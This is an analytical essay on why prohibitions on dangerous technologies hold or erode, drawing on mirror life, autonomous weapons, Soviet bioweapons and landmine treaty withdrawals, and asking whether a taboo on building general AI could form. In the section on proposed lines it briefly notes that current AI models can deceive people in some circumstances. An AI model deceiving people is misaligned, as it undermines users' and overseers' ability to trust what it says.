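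The people who hold this norm are therefore the ones most likely to have broken it. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, has said that nearly everyone agrees that making mirror life is "a very, very bad idea". But Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, adds that preventing it is proving difficult. Mirror-image molecules could make good medicines, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can produce them without any living mirror cell. Scientists therefore give up little by not making such a cell, but their useful research still brings them part of the way toward making one. Creating a living mirror cell would plainly break the norm, but it is much less clear whether scientists should stop earlier, for instance before building the mirror version of the machinery that makes proteins.

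Scientists who expect mirror life to become possible have been pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions, as Cara reported in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026). They have had some success in the United States, where the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on July 20, forbids federal funding for work that makes biological agents more harmful. A footnote adds that this "includes creation of mirror organisms". Scientists who fail to recognize and report forbidden work can lose federal life-science money for up to five years. The policy only encourages institutions that take no federal money to follow similar procedures, and another footnote says that stopping everyone would require new legislation. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu, no government had banned the research by law as of September 2026,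 and scientists disagreed about whether governments should ban it now.

The American policy also combines a ban on mirror organisms with more contested restrictions on a wide range of experiments on dangerous germs. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objected that shutting down these experiments would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. A scientist who supports the ban on mirror organisms may well oppose the policy as a whole.

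Mirror life is the best example of a profession objecting early, before anyone had a company or a career at stake. It is poor evidence that such a norm lasts, because nobody has been able to break it or has yet had much reason to want to.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each strike. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013 and wanted a ban before such weapons came into wide use. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the Red Cross, the UN secretary-general and Pope Leo have since called for binding rules, and a legal adviser to the Red Cross describes letting an algorithm decide whom to kill as a "moral red line".

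In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That is about half the world's states, well above the third that Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to need to reach its tipping point. But the convention decides by consensus, so a single member can block a decision.

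Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened during talks. Løvold works with a group that wants a treaty, but the sequence is still informative. On Monday Russia held up the agenda. By Thursday evening every important part of the proposal was in brackets, meaning that states had not agreed on it. By about two on Saturday morning the text called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions", but left open whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the prohibitions had been removed.

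States have until 2028 to work out a possible accord but have not committed to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States had proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines. Supporters of a treaty could still negotiate one elsewhere, as supporters of a land mine ban did, but the states that develop the most advanced weapons would probably stay out.

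These weapons became much more useful while the campaign was under way. In Ukraine both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can find its own target doesn't need the link. Humans still control most drones that kill people, though activists say armed forces have made limited use of fully autonomous ones in a few places. Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons out of sympathy for its cause. Governments that wanted to establish a taboo would have had to criticize a country they were helping to defend.

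The line between autonomous and human-controlled weapons is also hard to see. Armies have long used mines and missile defenses that fire without a human decision. A software update can make a drone that follows a pilot's orders autonomous, and an inspector might not be able to tell afterwards which version had been running. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can buy or build some of these weapons. Most states liked the norm that campaigners proposed, but the states with the most to lose never accepted it. No major military power has given up anything so far, so this is not a taboo that failed.

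### The Soviet biological weapons program

Biological weapons seem a much more promising subject for a ban, because revulsion against spreading disease is old and widespread. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had little need for them given its nuclear arsenal, and because a cheap weapon of mass killing would mostly help weaker states.

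The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsors, responded by expanding its program. The program employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. Much of the work went on under Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992.

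The treaty had no inspectors, which greatly changed the payoffs. In the repeated game, a state with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 could resist a temptation payoff, T, of up to 41 if its rival noticed a breach within a year. If the rival needs 17 years, the time from the treaty's entry into force to Yeltsin's admission, the effective discount factor falls to about 0.42 and the state can resist a T of only about 4.4. The United States suspected a breach sooner, after Sverdlovsk, but it had no proof and little punishment followed.

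Secrecy also protected the program from the norm. Soviet biologists could not discuss the work with foreign colleagues, and some thought they were only keeping up with the United States. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote that he had believed the United States was hiding a similar program until he toured American sites in 1991. The Soviet Union is not known to have used any of these weapons in war after signing the treaty. That is consistent with a norm that restrained the use of the weapons but did almost nothing to keep them from being made, though fear of nuclear retaliation would also have restrained their use.

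### Conditions that recur

The prohibitions that have held best have several features in common, and autonomous weapons and the Soviet program lack most of them.

| Technology | Clear line | Benefit given up | Who could make it | View of the profession | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloned children | Yes | Very small | Some skilled laboratories | Almost all opposed | No confirmed case |
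| Gene-edited children | Yes, once a pregnancy starts | Small but growing | Many laboratories and clinics | Mostly opposed for now | Three known children |
| Mirror life | Yes for a living cell, unclear before that | Small so far | Nobody yet | Almost all opposed | Never made |
| Autonomous weapons | No | Large in wartime | Many armies, firms and amateurs | Divided | Limited use, no binding rules |
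| Soviet biological weapons | Blurred by vaccine research | Large in Soviet leaders' eyes | A state with many laboratories | Silenced by secrecy | A vast hidden program |

These features occurred together, so we can't tell from five cases how much each contributes. The most serious gap in the evidence is that none of the prohibitions that held required anyone to give up a large benefit.

A bright line matters even more for making a technology than for using it, because people who develop something gradually have many chances to tell themselves that they haven't crossed the line yet. According to Chesterman, Maas argues in a later book that bans on whole AI techniques are unpromising, since most techniques also have harmless uses. Red lines have a better record, but someone has to specify the harm they are meant to prevent.

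A single defector can break a prohibition on making a technology, so the number of capable builders matters. If each capable laboratory had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the rule in any year, the probability that all of them would comply for thirty years would be about 74 percent with ten laboratories but only 5 percent with a hundred. These figures are invented and treat laboratories as independent. Real laboratories influence one another, so punishing one may deter the rest. The harm from a defection also depends on the technology. He Jiankui's editing of human embryos affected three children, and the norm against it survived. A mirror bacterium that escaped and multiplied might do harm that no one could undo.

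Maas adds that restraint has been easier when a project needed many years of work, had an uncertain reward and offered nothing profitable along the way. It also helped when one institution controlled the technology or the public disliked it. He thinks all these features are missing or weaker in AI, where companies can sell each improved model.

A profession can police itself only where its members know what their colleagues are doing and can object without serious harm to themselves. Adamala and her co-authors could publish their warning in a leading journal. A Soviet biologist who did the same would have gone to prison, and an engineer at an embryo-editing company would at least lose their job.

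## How norms weaken when the benefits of breaking them rise

The benefits of breaking the norms against cloned children and mirror bacteria have never risen greatly. The benefits of breaking the norm against anti-personnel mines have done so since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and five European states have left the treaty that bans these mines. Lawful exit is only one way a norm can weaken. Governments may also argue that the norm is wrong or doesn't cover their case, rename the forbidden act, or break the rule quietly while others ignore the violation.

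### Arguing over whether a norm is right, or over when it applies

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) argue in *Things We Lost in the Fire* that whether public argument over a norm is a sign of weakening depends on what people are arguing about. Scholars had often read any such argument as a sign of weakening. In a dispute over application, everyone accepts the norm but disagrees about whether it covers a particular case, or what it requires there. A dispute over validity begins when somebody denies that the norm should bind anyone. Nobody who drafts a rule can foresee every case, so disputes over application are normal and often make the rule clearer. Disputes over validity tend to weaken a norm, because governments that no longer accept it stop treating violations as wrong.

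Their example of a dispute over application is the "responsibility to protect", which UN members adopted in 2005. Under this norm, a state must protect its people from genocide and similar crimes, and other states should act through the Security Council if it fails. In 2008 the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, wanted to apply it to Myanmar, whose military government had refused foreign help after a cyclone. Other governments disagreed, and it became accepted that the norm doesn't usually cover natural disasters. Governments argued again over applying it to Libya and Syria, but hardly anyone denied that the responsibility exists.

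A norm can have very little effect even when everyone accepts it in principle. Since 2011 the Security Council has not authorized force against a government to protect its people, despite atrocities in Syria and Myanmar. This seems to fit the argument in *International Norm Disputes* (2023), which compares six cases from the slave trade to torture, that disputes over how to apply a norm leave it robust unless the disputes become permanent.

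The ban on commercial whaling shows how open rejection can weaken a norm. The International Whaling Commission adopted it in 1982, officially as a temporary measure while scientists worked out how many whales were left. By the end of the decade commercial whaling had stopped, partly because the United States threatened whaling countries with sanctions. Scientists then found that some species, such as minke whales, were not endangered. Whaling states wanted to hunt those again, but opponents, many of whom had come to think that killing whales was wrong, blocked any change. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Iceland in 2006. Several Caribbean and African governments with little interest in whaling also attacked the ban, saying that it let rich countries decide what others may eat.

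Deitelhoff and Zimmermann blame the campaigners' tactics and the commission's rules. Sanctions and assaults on whaling ships turned whaling into a matter of national principle. The commission had no body that could settle disputes, and changing the ban required a three-quarters majority.

Demand for whale meat was falling throughout, so the ban came under attack while the economic benefits of breaking it were shrinking. A payoff theorist could count the votes politicians gained by defying foreigners as a benefit, but those gains came largely from the efforts to enforce the ban. Later events support the prediction that the norm would weaken but not collapse. In 2018 the commission rejected a Japanese proposal to allow commercial whaling by 41 votes to 27. Japan left the following year and began hunting commercially in its own waters, but it also ended its long-running Antarctic hunt.

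### Giving the forbidden act another name

A government that wants to escape a norm has good reason not to reject it openly. It can instead claim that the norm does not cover what it is doing. In August 2002, US Justice Department lawyers secretly advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure. The CIA could then waterboard prisoners, making them feel they were drowning, while American officials continued to say that the United States did not torture.

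This looks like a dispute over application, yet it did far more damage than the argument over the cyclone. The opinion permitted much of what the norm had forbidden, and because it was secret, nobody outside the government could object at first. So the effect of a dispute depends on whether it takes place in public, as well as on whether it concerns validity or application. *How Norms Die* (2014) uses the norms against torture and assassination in American policy as examples of norms that failed after they had seemed well internalized.

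After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials expected much more benefit from torture because they thought a prisoner might know about the next attack. A Senate committee concluded in 2014 that the CIA's interrogation methods were not an effective way to get intelligence. So the temptation to break a norm can rise when people expect more from the forbidden act, even if it would achieve no more than before. The norm later recovered to some extent. President Obama ended the CIA's interrogation program in January 2009, and in 2015 Congress restricted interrogators to the methods in the army's field manual.

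### Breaking the rule quietly

Mercenaries fought in Congo and Angola in the 1960s and 1970s, and the UN condemned them. Companies that sold combat services in the 1990s met immediate criticism and disappeared, while those that only guarded people and buildings stayed in business. In 2013, governments began buying combat services again. In *The Anti-mercenary norm and the Market for Combat Force*, Petersohn counts eleven contracts up to 2019, nine of which lasted several years. Nigeria hired about 100 contractors to help fight the jihadist group Boko Haram, the United Arab Emirates sent Colombians to Yemen, and Russia used the Wagner Group in Syria and Ukraine. This time no government asked for the norm to change, and there was no wide outcry.

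Petersohn explains the silence with game theory. Some governments gain by hiring fighters and others gain by keeping the norm. A government that keeps the norm would rather not punish violators, because it loses something by doing so, but it loses standing if people see it ignore a violation. Suppose it loses 2 units by punishing and 10 by being seen to do nothing. It will punish if the chance of being seen is above 20 percent. If the violator is discreet enough to lower that chance to 10 percent, the government loses only 1 unit on average by looking away. Both sides then prefer to keep up what Petersohn calls a "compliance façade".

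The explanation fits the eleven contracts well, but Petersohn has to infer the governments' motives from their actions. Wagner's later history offers some further support. In September 2022 Yevgeny Prigozhin publicly admitted founding the group, and four months later the United States designated it a transnational criminal organization. But Russia was at war in Ukraine by then, so the United States had other reasons to act against Wagner.

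### Whether norms die

In a 2012 paper that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann summarize, Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argued that a norm starts to erode when violations go unpunished, and that the norm against mercenaries had disappeared. In Petersohn's later game-theoretic model, the norm survives, with a few governments breaking it indefinitely while most keep it. Governments that break the norm would have no reason to pretend to comply if it had disappeared.

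Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, use six cases to explain why some norms disappear and others only shrink. Both outcomes require challengers who are stronger than the norm's defenders. Which one follows depends on how precise the norm is and whether its surroundings are changing. A precise norm in changing surroundings disappears because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, while a vague norm in stable surroundings shrinks because it is interpreted more narrowly.

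A bright-line rule makes violations easy to see, but it leaves little room for an exception that might keep a reluctant member's support. If a town tells drivers to be considerate, it can adjust what it means by that when delivery vans get heavier, but if it has banned all vehicles over two tons, it has to repeal the ban or do without deliveries.

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, dispute four alleged cases of norm death: the norms against mercenaries, torture and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the rule that states should declare war before fighting. They find that these norms became obsolete, changed or were replaced, but did not vanish. In their view, scholars are wrong to study each norm alone and to judge its strength by compliance. Norms belong to larger structures that help them recover. The ban on torture, for example, is tied to other rules on the treatment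 of prisoners, which survived the CIA's program.

This is persuasive as history, and the long view reveals recoveries that a ten-year study would miss. But Percy and Sandholtz count a norm as dead only when it has ceased to exist in any form. By that standard, a norm could survive while restraining almost nobody who wants to break it. For a dangerous technology, we need to know whether the norm restrains the governments with the most to gain from breaking it, when that gain is greatest.

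### The landmine treaty and the countries that left it

The ban on anti-personnel mines was a model case of campaigners stigmatizing a weapon that armies had used for generations. By the mid-1990s, negotiations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had produced only modest limits on mines, because every state had to agree. In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference of 50 states by inviting them to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban, and they did. Members of the Ottawa Treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make or keep anti-personnel mines, and cannot join with reservations. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and for years even the major states outside the treaty largely avoided using them.

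The five countries that left are all close to Russia.

| Country | Joined | Exit took effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lithuania | 2003 | December 27, 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | December 27, 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | December 27, 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | January 10, 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | February 20, 2026 |

The countries leaving the Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, cited the "security situation in our region", according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). In March 2025 the defense ministers of Poland and the Baltic states jointly recommended leaving because the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. The ministers promised to keep protecting civilians under the laws of war. Finland's parliament approved its exit by 157 votes to 18. Poland and Finland now plan to make millions of mines, Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports.

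Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal cannot take effect while the country is at war. Instead, it told the United Nations it was suspending the treaty. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. The Landmine Monitor, the yearly report of the campaign that won the ban, found that Ukraine has been using mines and that Russia has used them on a large scale.

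The mine ban treaty relies almost entirely on stigma to keep countries from leaving, and the remaining members have mostly responded to the withdrawals with regret and appeals. Canada still calls the treaty "a core priority", but the countries it would have to criticize are its NATO allies. In June 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged states to recommit to ending the production and use of mines, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026).

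The departures have not led to a wider exodus. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined during the past year, and the treaty has 162 members. The two Pacific island countries gave up little by joining. Lebanon's decision is more significant, given its recent wars with Israel. Most other members have no Russian army nearby, though, so their staying shows only that they keep the norm when it requires little sacrifice.

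Payoffs can easily explain the withdrawals. Suppose mines would spare a country 500 units of damage in an invasion, and the stigma of having them does 3 units of harm a year. If the chance of invasion is one in a thousand each year, mines prevent an expected 0.5 units of damage a year, and the country stays in the treaty. If the chance rises to one in fifty, they prevent 10, and the country leaves. These numbers are invented, but they show how the expected benefit of mines can grow twentyfold without any change in the weapon. The states with the most to gain also left first, as this explanation predicts.

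The dates of joining support the same conclusion. Finland stayed out for more than a decade because its army relied on mines to defend a border of over 1,300 kilometers. Poland signed in 1997 but took fifteen years to ratify. Both joined when a war with Russia seemed remote, and they may have done so mainly to protect their reputation with their European partners.

Some of the evidence suggests a real commitment, at least to the law. All five countries gave the six months' notice that the treaty requires and explained their decisions publicly. They waited three years after the invasion to decide, though slow government could account for that. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said in April 2025 that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma and make it easier for warring groups elsewhere to use mines. But Norway's border with Russia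 is only about 200 kilometers long and in the far north, so Norway gives up less by staying in than Finland would. Norway had also hosted the final negotiations on the treaty and had more of its reputation invested in it.

These five states seem to have followed the norm to avoid the penalty for breaking it, without internalizing it. A government that no longer considered mines an option would have strengthened its border in other ways, as Norway's presumably will. The penalty was enough to keep the five in the treaty for as long as they felt safe.

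Panke and Petersohn's argument about precision helps explain why the five countries left altogether. They argued that a complete ban no longer suited countries next to Russia, not that Angola or Cambodia should have mines again. Ordinarily, that would be a dispute over how to apply the rule. But the treaty has no exceptions to argue about, so a government that wanted mines had to violate it or leave. An exception for countries under threat might have kept these five in, but many others would have claimed it. In 1997, the negotiators refused the United States an exception for Korea for much the same reason.

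Whether the landmine norm is now weak depends on the measure. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) reports that scholars reach competing conclusions because some look at a norm's legal standing, others at compliance and others at agreement. Most of the world's states still belong to the landmine treaty. Casualties reached 6,929 in 2025, the most since 2020, but half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, and the countries that left the treaty had little to do with the rise. The norm looks much weaker when judged by how states behave once they expect to need the weapon, which is the measure that matters here.

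### Tragic choices and offers of money

Governments that leave a treaty have to persuade their own citizens, many of whom may have found the forbidden weapon repugnant. Philip Tetlock's research suggests how they can. In an experiment he published with colleagues in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a transplant to save a boy's life or use the money for other hospital needs. They thought less of an administrator who decided slowly, even one who eventually saved the boy. When the choice was between the lives of two boys, they thought more highly of an administrator who agonized over it. The first reaction resembles that of the partner in the envelope game, who objects to looking as well as to defecting.

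Tetlock found that redescribing a choice between a sacred value and money as a tragic choice between two sacred values can overcome people's outrage. A politician who called landmines good value would invite disgust, but one who said that they may maim some civilians but will save the nation from occupation would be weighing lives against lives. The case for leaving the Ottawa Treaty took the second form. We can't tell how much the framing mattered, because the danger from Russia was real and might have persuaded people anyway.

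Offering people more does not always persuade them to give up an absolute commitment. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues tested this in 2007 with Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Each person considered a peace deal that required a painful concession, such as giving up land or the refugees' right to return. Some saw the deal alone, some saw it with money or other material benefits added, and some saw a version in which the other side also gave up something it held sacred. The added benefits made the deal more appealing to people who could imagine compromising, but made those who regarded the issue as sacred angrier and more supportive of violence. This second group opposed the deal less when the other side also gave up something sacred.

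A payoff-based model does not easily explain people who resist more as the offer grows. *Cultural evolution in adaptive management of grassroots activism in BC, Canada* summarizes Atran's explanation that people who feel their group is under threat treat offers to trade away the values at stake as attacks, and hold those values more strongly. *What Sustains Wars*, a review of this research, warns that attempts to buy off committed fighters could backfire for the same reason.

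However, in these experiments somebody, usually the enemy or its allies, offered the benefit. Finland saw a benefit in mines from its own assessment of the danger, so there was no offer for the Finns to find insulting. The results therefore do not imply that a norm gets stronger whenever breaking it becomes more useful. They also measure what ordinary people say about hypothetical deals, not what governments decide.

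Sacred values can also work against restraint. In 2010 Morteza Dehghani and colleagues found that a small but politically significant minority of Iranians treated their country's nuclear energy program as sacred. These people became angrier when offered economic rewards for giving it up or threatened with punishment. The pattern did not hold for nuclear weapons. Since the program was only a few decades old, the value must have formed quickly, probably in part because the government presented the program as a matter of national dignity and foreign governments tried to stop it.

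In the repeated game, a higher penalty always makes restraint easier to sustain. Among these Iranians a penalty had the opposite effect, as American sanctions did in the whaling countries. Outsiders who want a state to abandon a technology may therefore do better to concede something they value themselves than to increase the penalty for refusing. This applies only to a committed minority, though, and a government may still yield to sanctions that its most devoted citizens resent.

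### Which changes in payoffs norms have survived

Norms have met several kinds of change in payoffs, and their record varies a good deal with the kind.

| Change in payoffs | Case | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weapon becomes cheaper and easier to use | Small nuclear weapons since the 1950s | The norm held |
| Breaking the norm might win or shorten one war | Nuclear weapons in Vietnam, gas in the Pacific | The norm held |
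| The benefit that leaders expect jumps after an attack | Torture after 2001 | The norm failed for some years, then partly recovered |
| The penalty falls because others look away | Mercenaries since 2013 | A few governments broke the norm quietly |
| The danger to a country rises and looks lasting | Landmines near Russia | The most exposed members left and the rest stayed |

The norms held in cases where the government could survive a defeat or expected to win anyway. The United States lost in Vietnam, but it was never in danger of occupation. The Ottawa Treaty members exposed to Russia thought they might be in such danger, and because the danger had no obvious end, they could not easily wait for the temptation to pass. They were also restraining themselves while Russia, which had never joined, used mines freely, so in terms of the repeated game, their restraint brought none in return.

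Restraint has occasionally survived a threat to a country's existence. In October 1973, as Egyptian and Syrian forces advanced, the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reportedly refused her defense minister's request to prepare a nuclear demonstration. The worst of that crisis, however, lasted only a few days. Germany did not use its nerve gas even as it collapsed in 1945, but the Allies could have retaliated against its cities. We can't tell from either case whether a norm alone would hold if the danger lasted for years and the enemy could not retaliate in kind.

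## Could a taboo on building general AI form?

The norms against gas, mines and nuclear weapons already existed when the benefits of breaking them rose. A norm against building general AI would have to form first, while companies are racing to build it. The argument that it could form has four premises:

1. A movement with prominent voices condemns building general AI.
2. There is a clear category of thing to condemn.
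3. Building it violates morals that people already hold.
4. The major states come to accept the line.

The movement against building general AI has grown quickly since 2025. But its campaigners mostly argue that building it is dangerous, and much less often that it is wrong, and they disagree about what to forbid. Most Americans want AI companies to slow down, but few want them to stop, and President Trump rejects even a slowdown.

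### The campaigners and their reasons

In 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller forecast a moral backlash that could slow AI more than regulation would. He argued that generations of science fiction had prepared people for such a backlash, and that job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-enabled violence would trigger it. He expected that once people saw AI research as evil, friends and partners would shun the researchers, who could easily move to respectable fields such as cybersecurity. Investors would avoid AI companies, as many already avoid makers of tobacco and weapons.

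Miller's mechanism needs no treaty, because the penalty falls on individual engineers and investors. However, the backlash may not extend to general AI. Fake pornography and many job losses come from AI that already exists, so angry voters may demand rules only for those products. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that about 53 percent of Americans are now very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41 percent a year earlier. A company can respond to that concern by using cleaner power while it continues to build general AI.

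Other campaigners have opposed superintelligence directly. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon among the signatories. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement, by the institute's count.

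Those conditions make the statement less than a call for a taboo. The taboo on slavery, for example, does not depend on whether scientists can agree on a safe way to practice it. The wording is closer to the "not yet" that scientists adopted for gene-edited babies in 2015, whose conditions companies are now trying to meet.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), compiled for the institute, gives the signatories' various reasons. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". That is the language of a taboo, but most of the others wrote about danger and control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, complained that the companies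 had never asked for humanity's consent.

Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in anyone building a technology that could overpower every government. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes nearly the same argument in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then assemble a coalition of states. Browne recalls that scientists on the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere but calculated that the risk was negligible, whereas today's leading AI scientists have not reached that conclusion about the risk from AI.

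In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Breaking the ban could bring up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Sanders argues that the technology is dangerous, and also that a handful of rich men have no right to decide humanity's future. The second argument is moral, but it is directed more at the people deciding than at what they would build.

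People inside the industry have asked for less. In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed a letter saying that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Two months later Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress, but explicitly not a halt, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that an extra year or two of work on safety could greatly reduce the risk.

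| Who | Demand | Main appeal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 statement | Prohibition until superintelligence is safe and the public accepts it | Danger and consent, with a few signatories calling it immoral |
| Miotti | Treaty banning superintelligence | Shared interest |
| Browne | British ban, then a coalition | Shared interest, and leaders' duty to heed scientists |
| Sanders and Casar | Permanent ban, with a pause on advanced AI | Danger, and the wrong of a few companies deciding for everyone |
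| Employees' letter | An option to buy time | Prudence |
| Amodei | Slower progress without a halt | Costs and benefits |

An appeal to danger can still contribute to a taboo, as fear of fallout did with nuclear weapons. But an argument from self-interest persuades only those who accept its estimate of the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values winning the race to superintelligence at 20 units and losing control at −1,000. If it puts the chance of losing control at 10 percent, building has an expected value of −82 and the government should hold back. If it puts the chance at 1 percent, the expected value is about +10. The break-even point is about 2 percent, so governments that agree on everything except the odds can reach opposite conclusions. If a laboratory convinced a government that its methods were safe, this reason for restraint would also disappear, but a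 moral objection to building general AI would remain.

### Four possible lines

The arrival of general AI would be harder to recognize than a nuclear explosion, because companies improve their models step by step and people disagree about which abilities count. On September 3, 2026, the day Sanders announced the coming bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as general AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Nobody can settle by inspecting the model whether it is already too late for a taboo on building general AI.

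Campaigners have mostly chosen to oppose superintelligence, which sounds more alarming than general AI and hasn't been built yet. But their definitions differ. The institute behind the 2025 statement defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar's summary covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that only matches people is general AI by most definitions, so their ban would cover systems well below what most people mean by superintelligence.

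The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Regulators could test for these precursors before anyone built a superintelligence. But current models can already deceive people in some circumstances, so a strict reading of the bill would forbid products already on sale.

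Trump blurred the meaning of "superintelligence" further in September, when he told the United Nations that he would use the word for AI because "artificial" makes it sound fake. If that usage spread, campaigners who condemned superintelligence would also be condemning the tools their audience uses to write emails.

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is much easier to check. Miotti points out that the most advanced chips come almost entirely from one Taiwanese manufacturer and that large data centers are visible from space. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. But a fixed limit catches fewer dangerous systems as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ operations to train today and better algorithms halve that number every year. After four years it would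 take about 6 × 10²⁵, so a company could build it without exceeding a limit of 10²⁶. Miotti accepts that the resources needed could shrink until monitoring becomes impossible.

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a newer measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants rival laboratories to agree on a perplexity at which to stop. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely fragments. Laboratories usually report its logarithm, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. With natural logarithms, that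 is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not cross a first limit until they could monitor their models' behavior well enough.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 that each company measures the loss on its own private code, so their figures are not comparable. The measure also covers only the first stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index because o1 gained abilities in later training. Kaplan warned that capping the first stage would push companies to do more of this later training, in which they reward a model for high-scoring answers, and that this could be more dangerous.

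| Proposed line | Could outsiders tell when someone crosses it? | Would crossing it strike people as wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General AI | No, and companies may already have crossed it | Some people |
| Superintelligence | Perhaps only afterwards | Many people |
| Training compute | Mostly, from chips and power use | Hardly anyone |
| Perplexity | Only with access to a company's tests | Hardly anyone |

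So inspectors can't check whether a developer has crossed the line people fear, and most people attach no meaning to the limits that inspectors could check. Governments might use both kinds of line, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does by combining a category that people abhor with schedules of particular chemicals. A ban on superintelligence could similarly use a compute limit as its legal test. But training a model slightly over the limit would look more like breaking a regulation than doing something abhorrent, so public disgust would depend on people connecting the limit to what they feared.

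### What most people want

Polls in 2026 consistently found Americans uneasy about how fast AI is moving. The table combines polls gathered in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) with a survey by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

| Poll | What it asked | Answers |
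| --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News, January | Whether the use of AI "is moving too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace" | Too quickly 59%, right pace 33%, too slowly 6% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | What US companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development" | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep the current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
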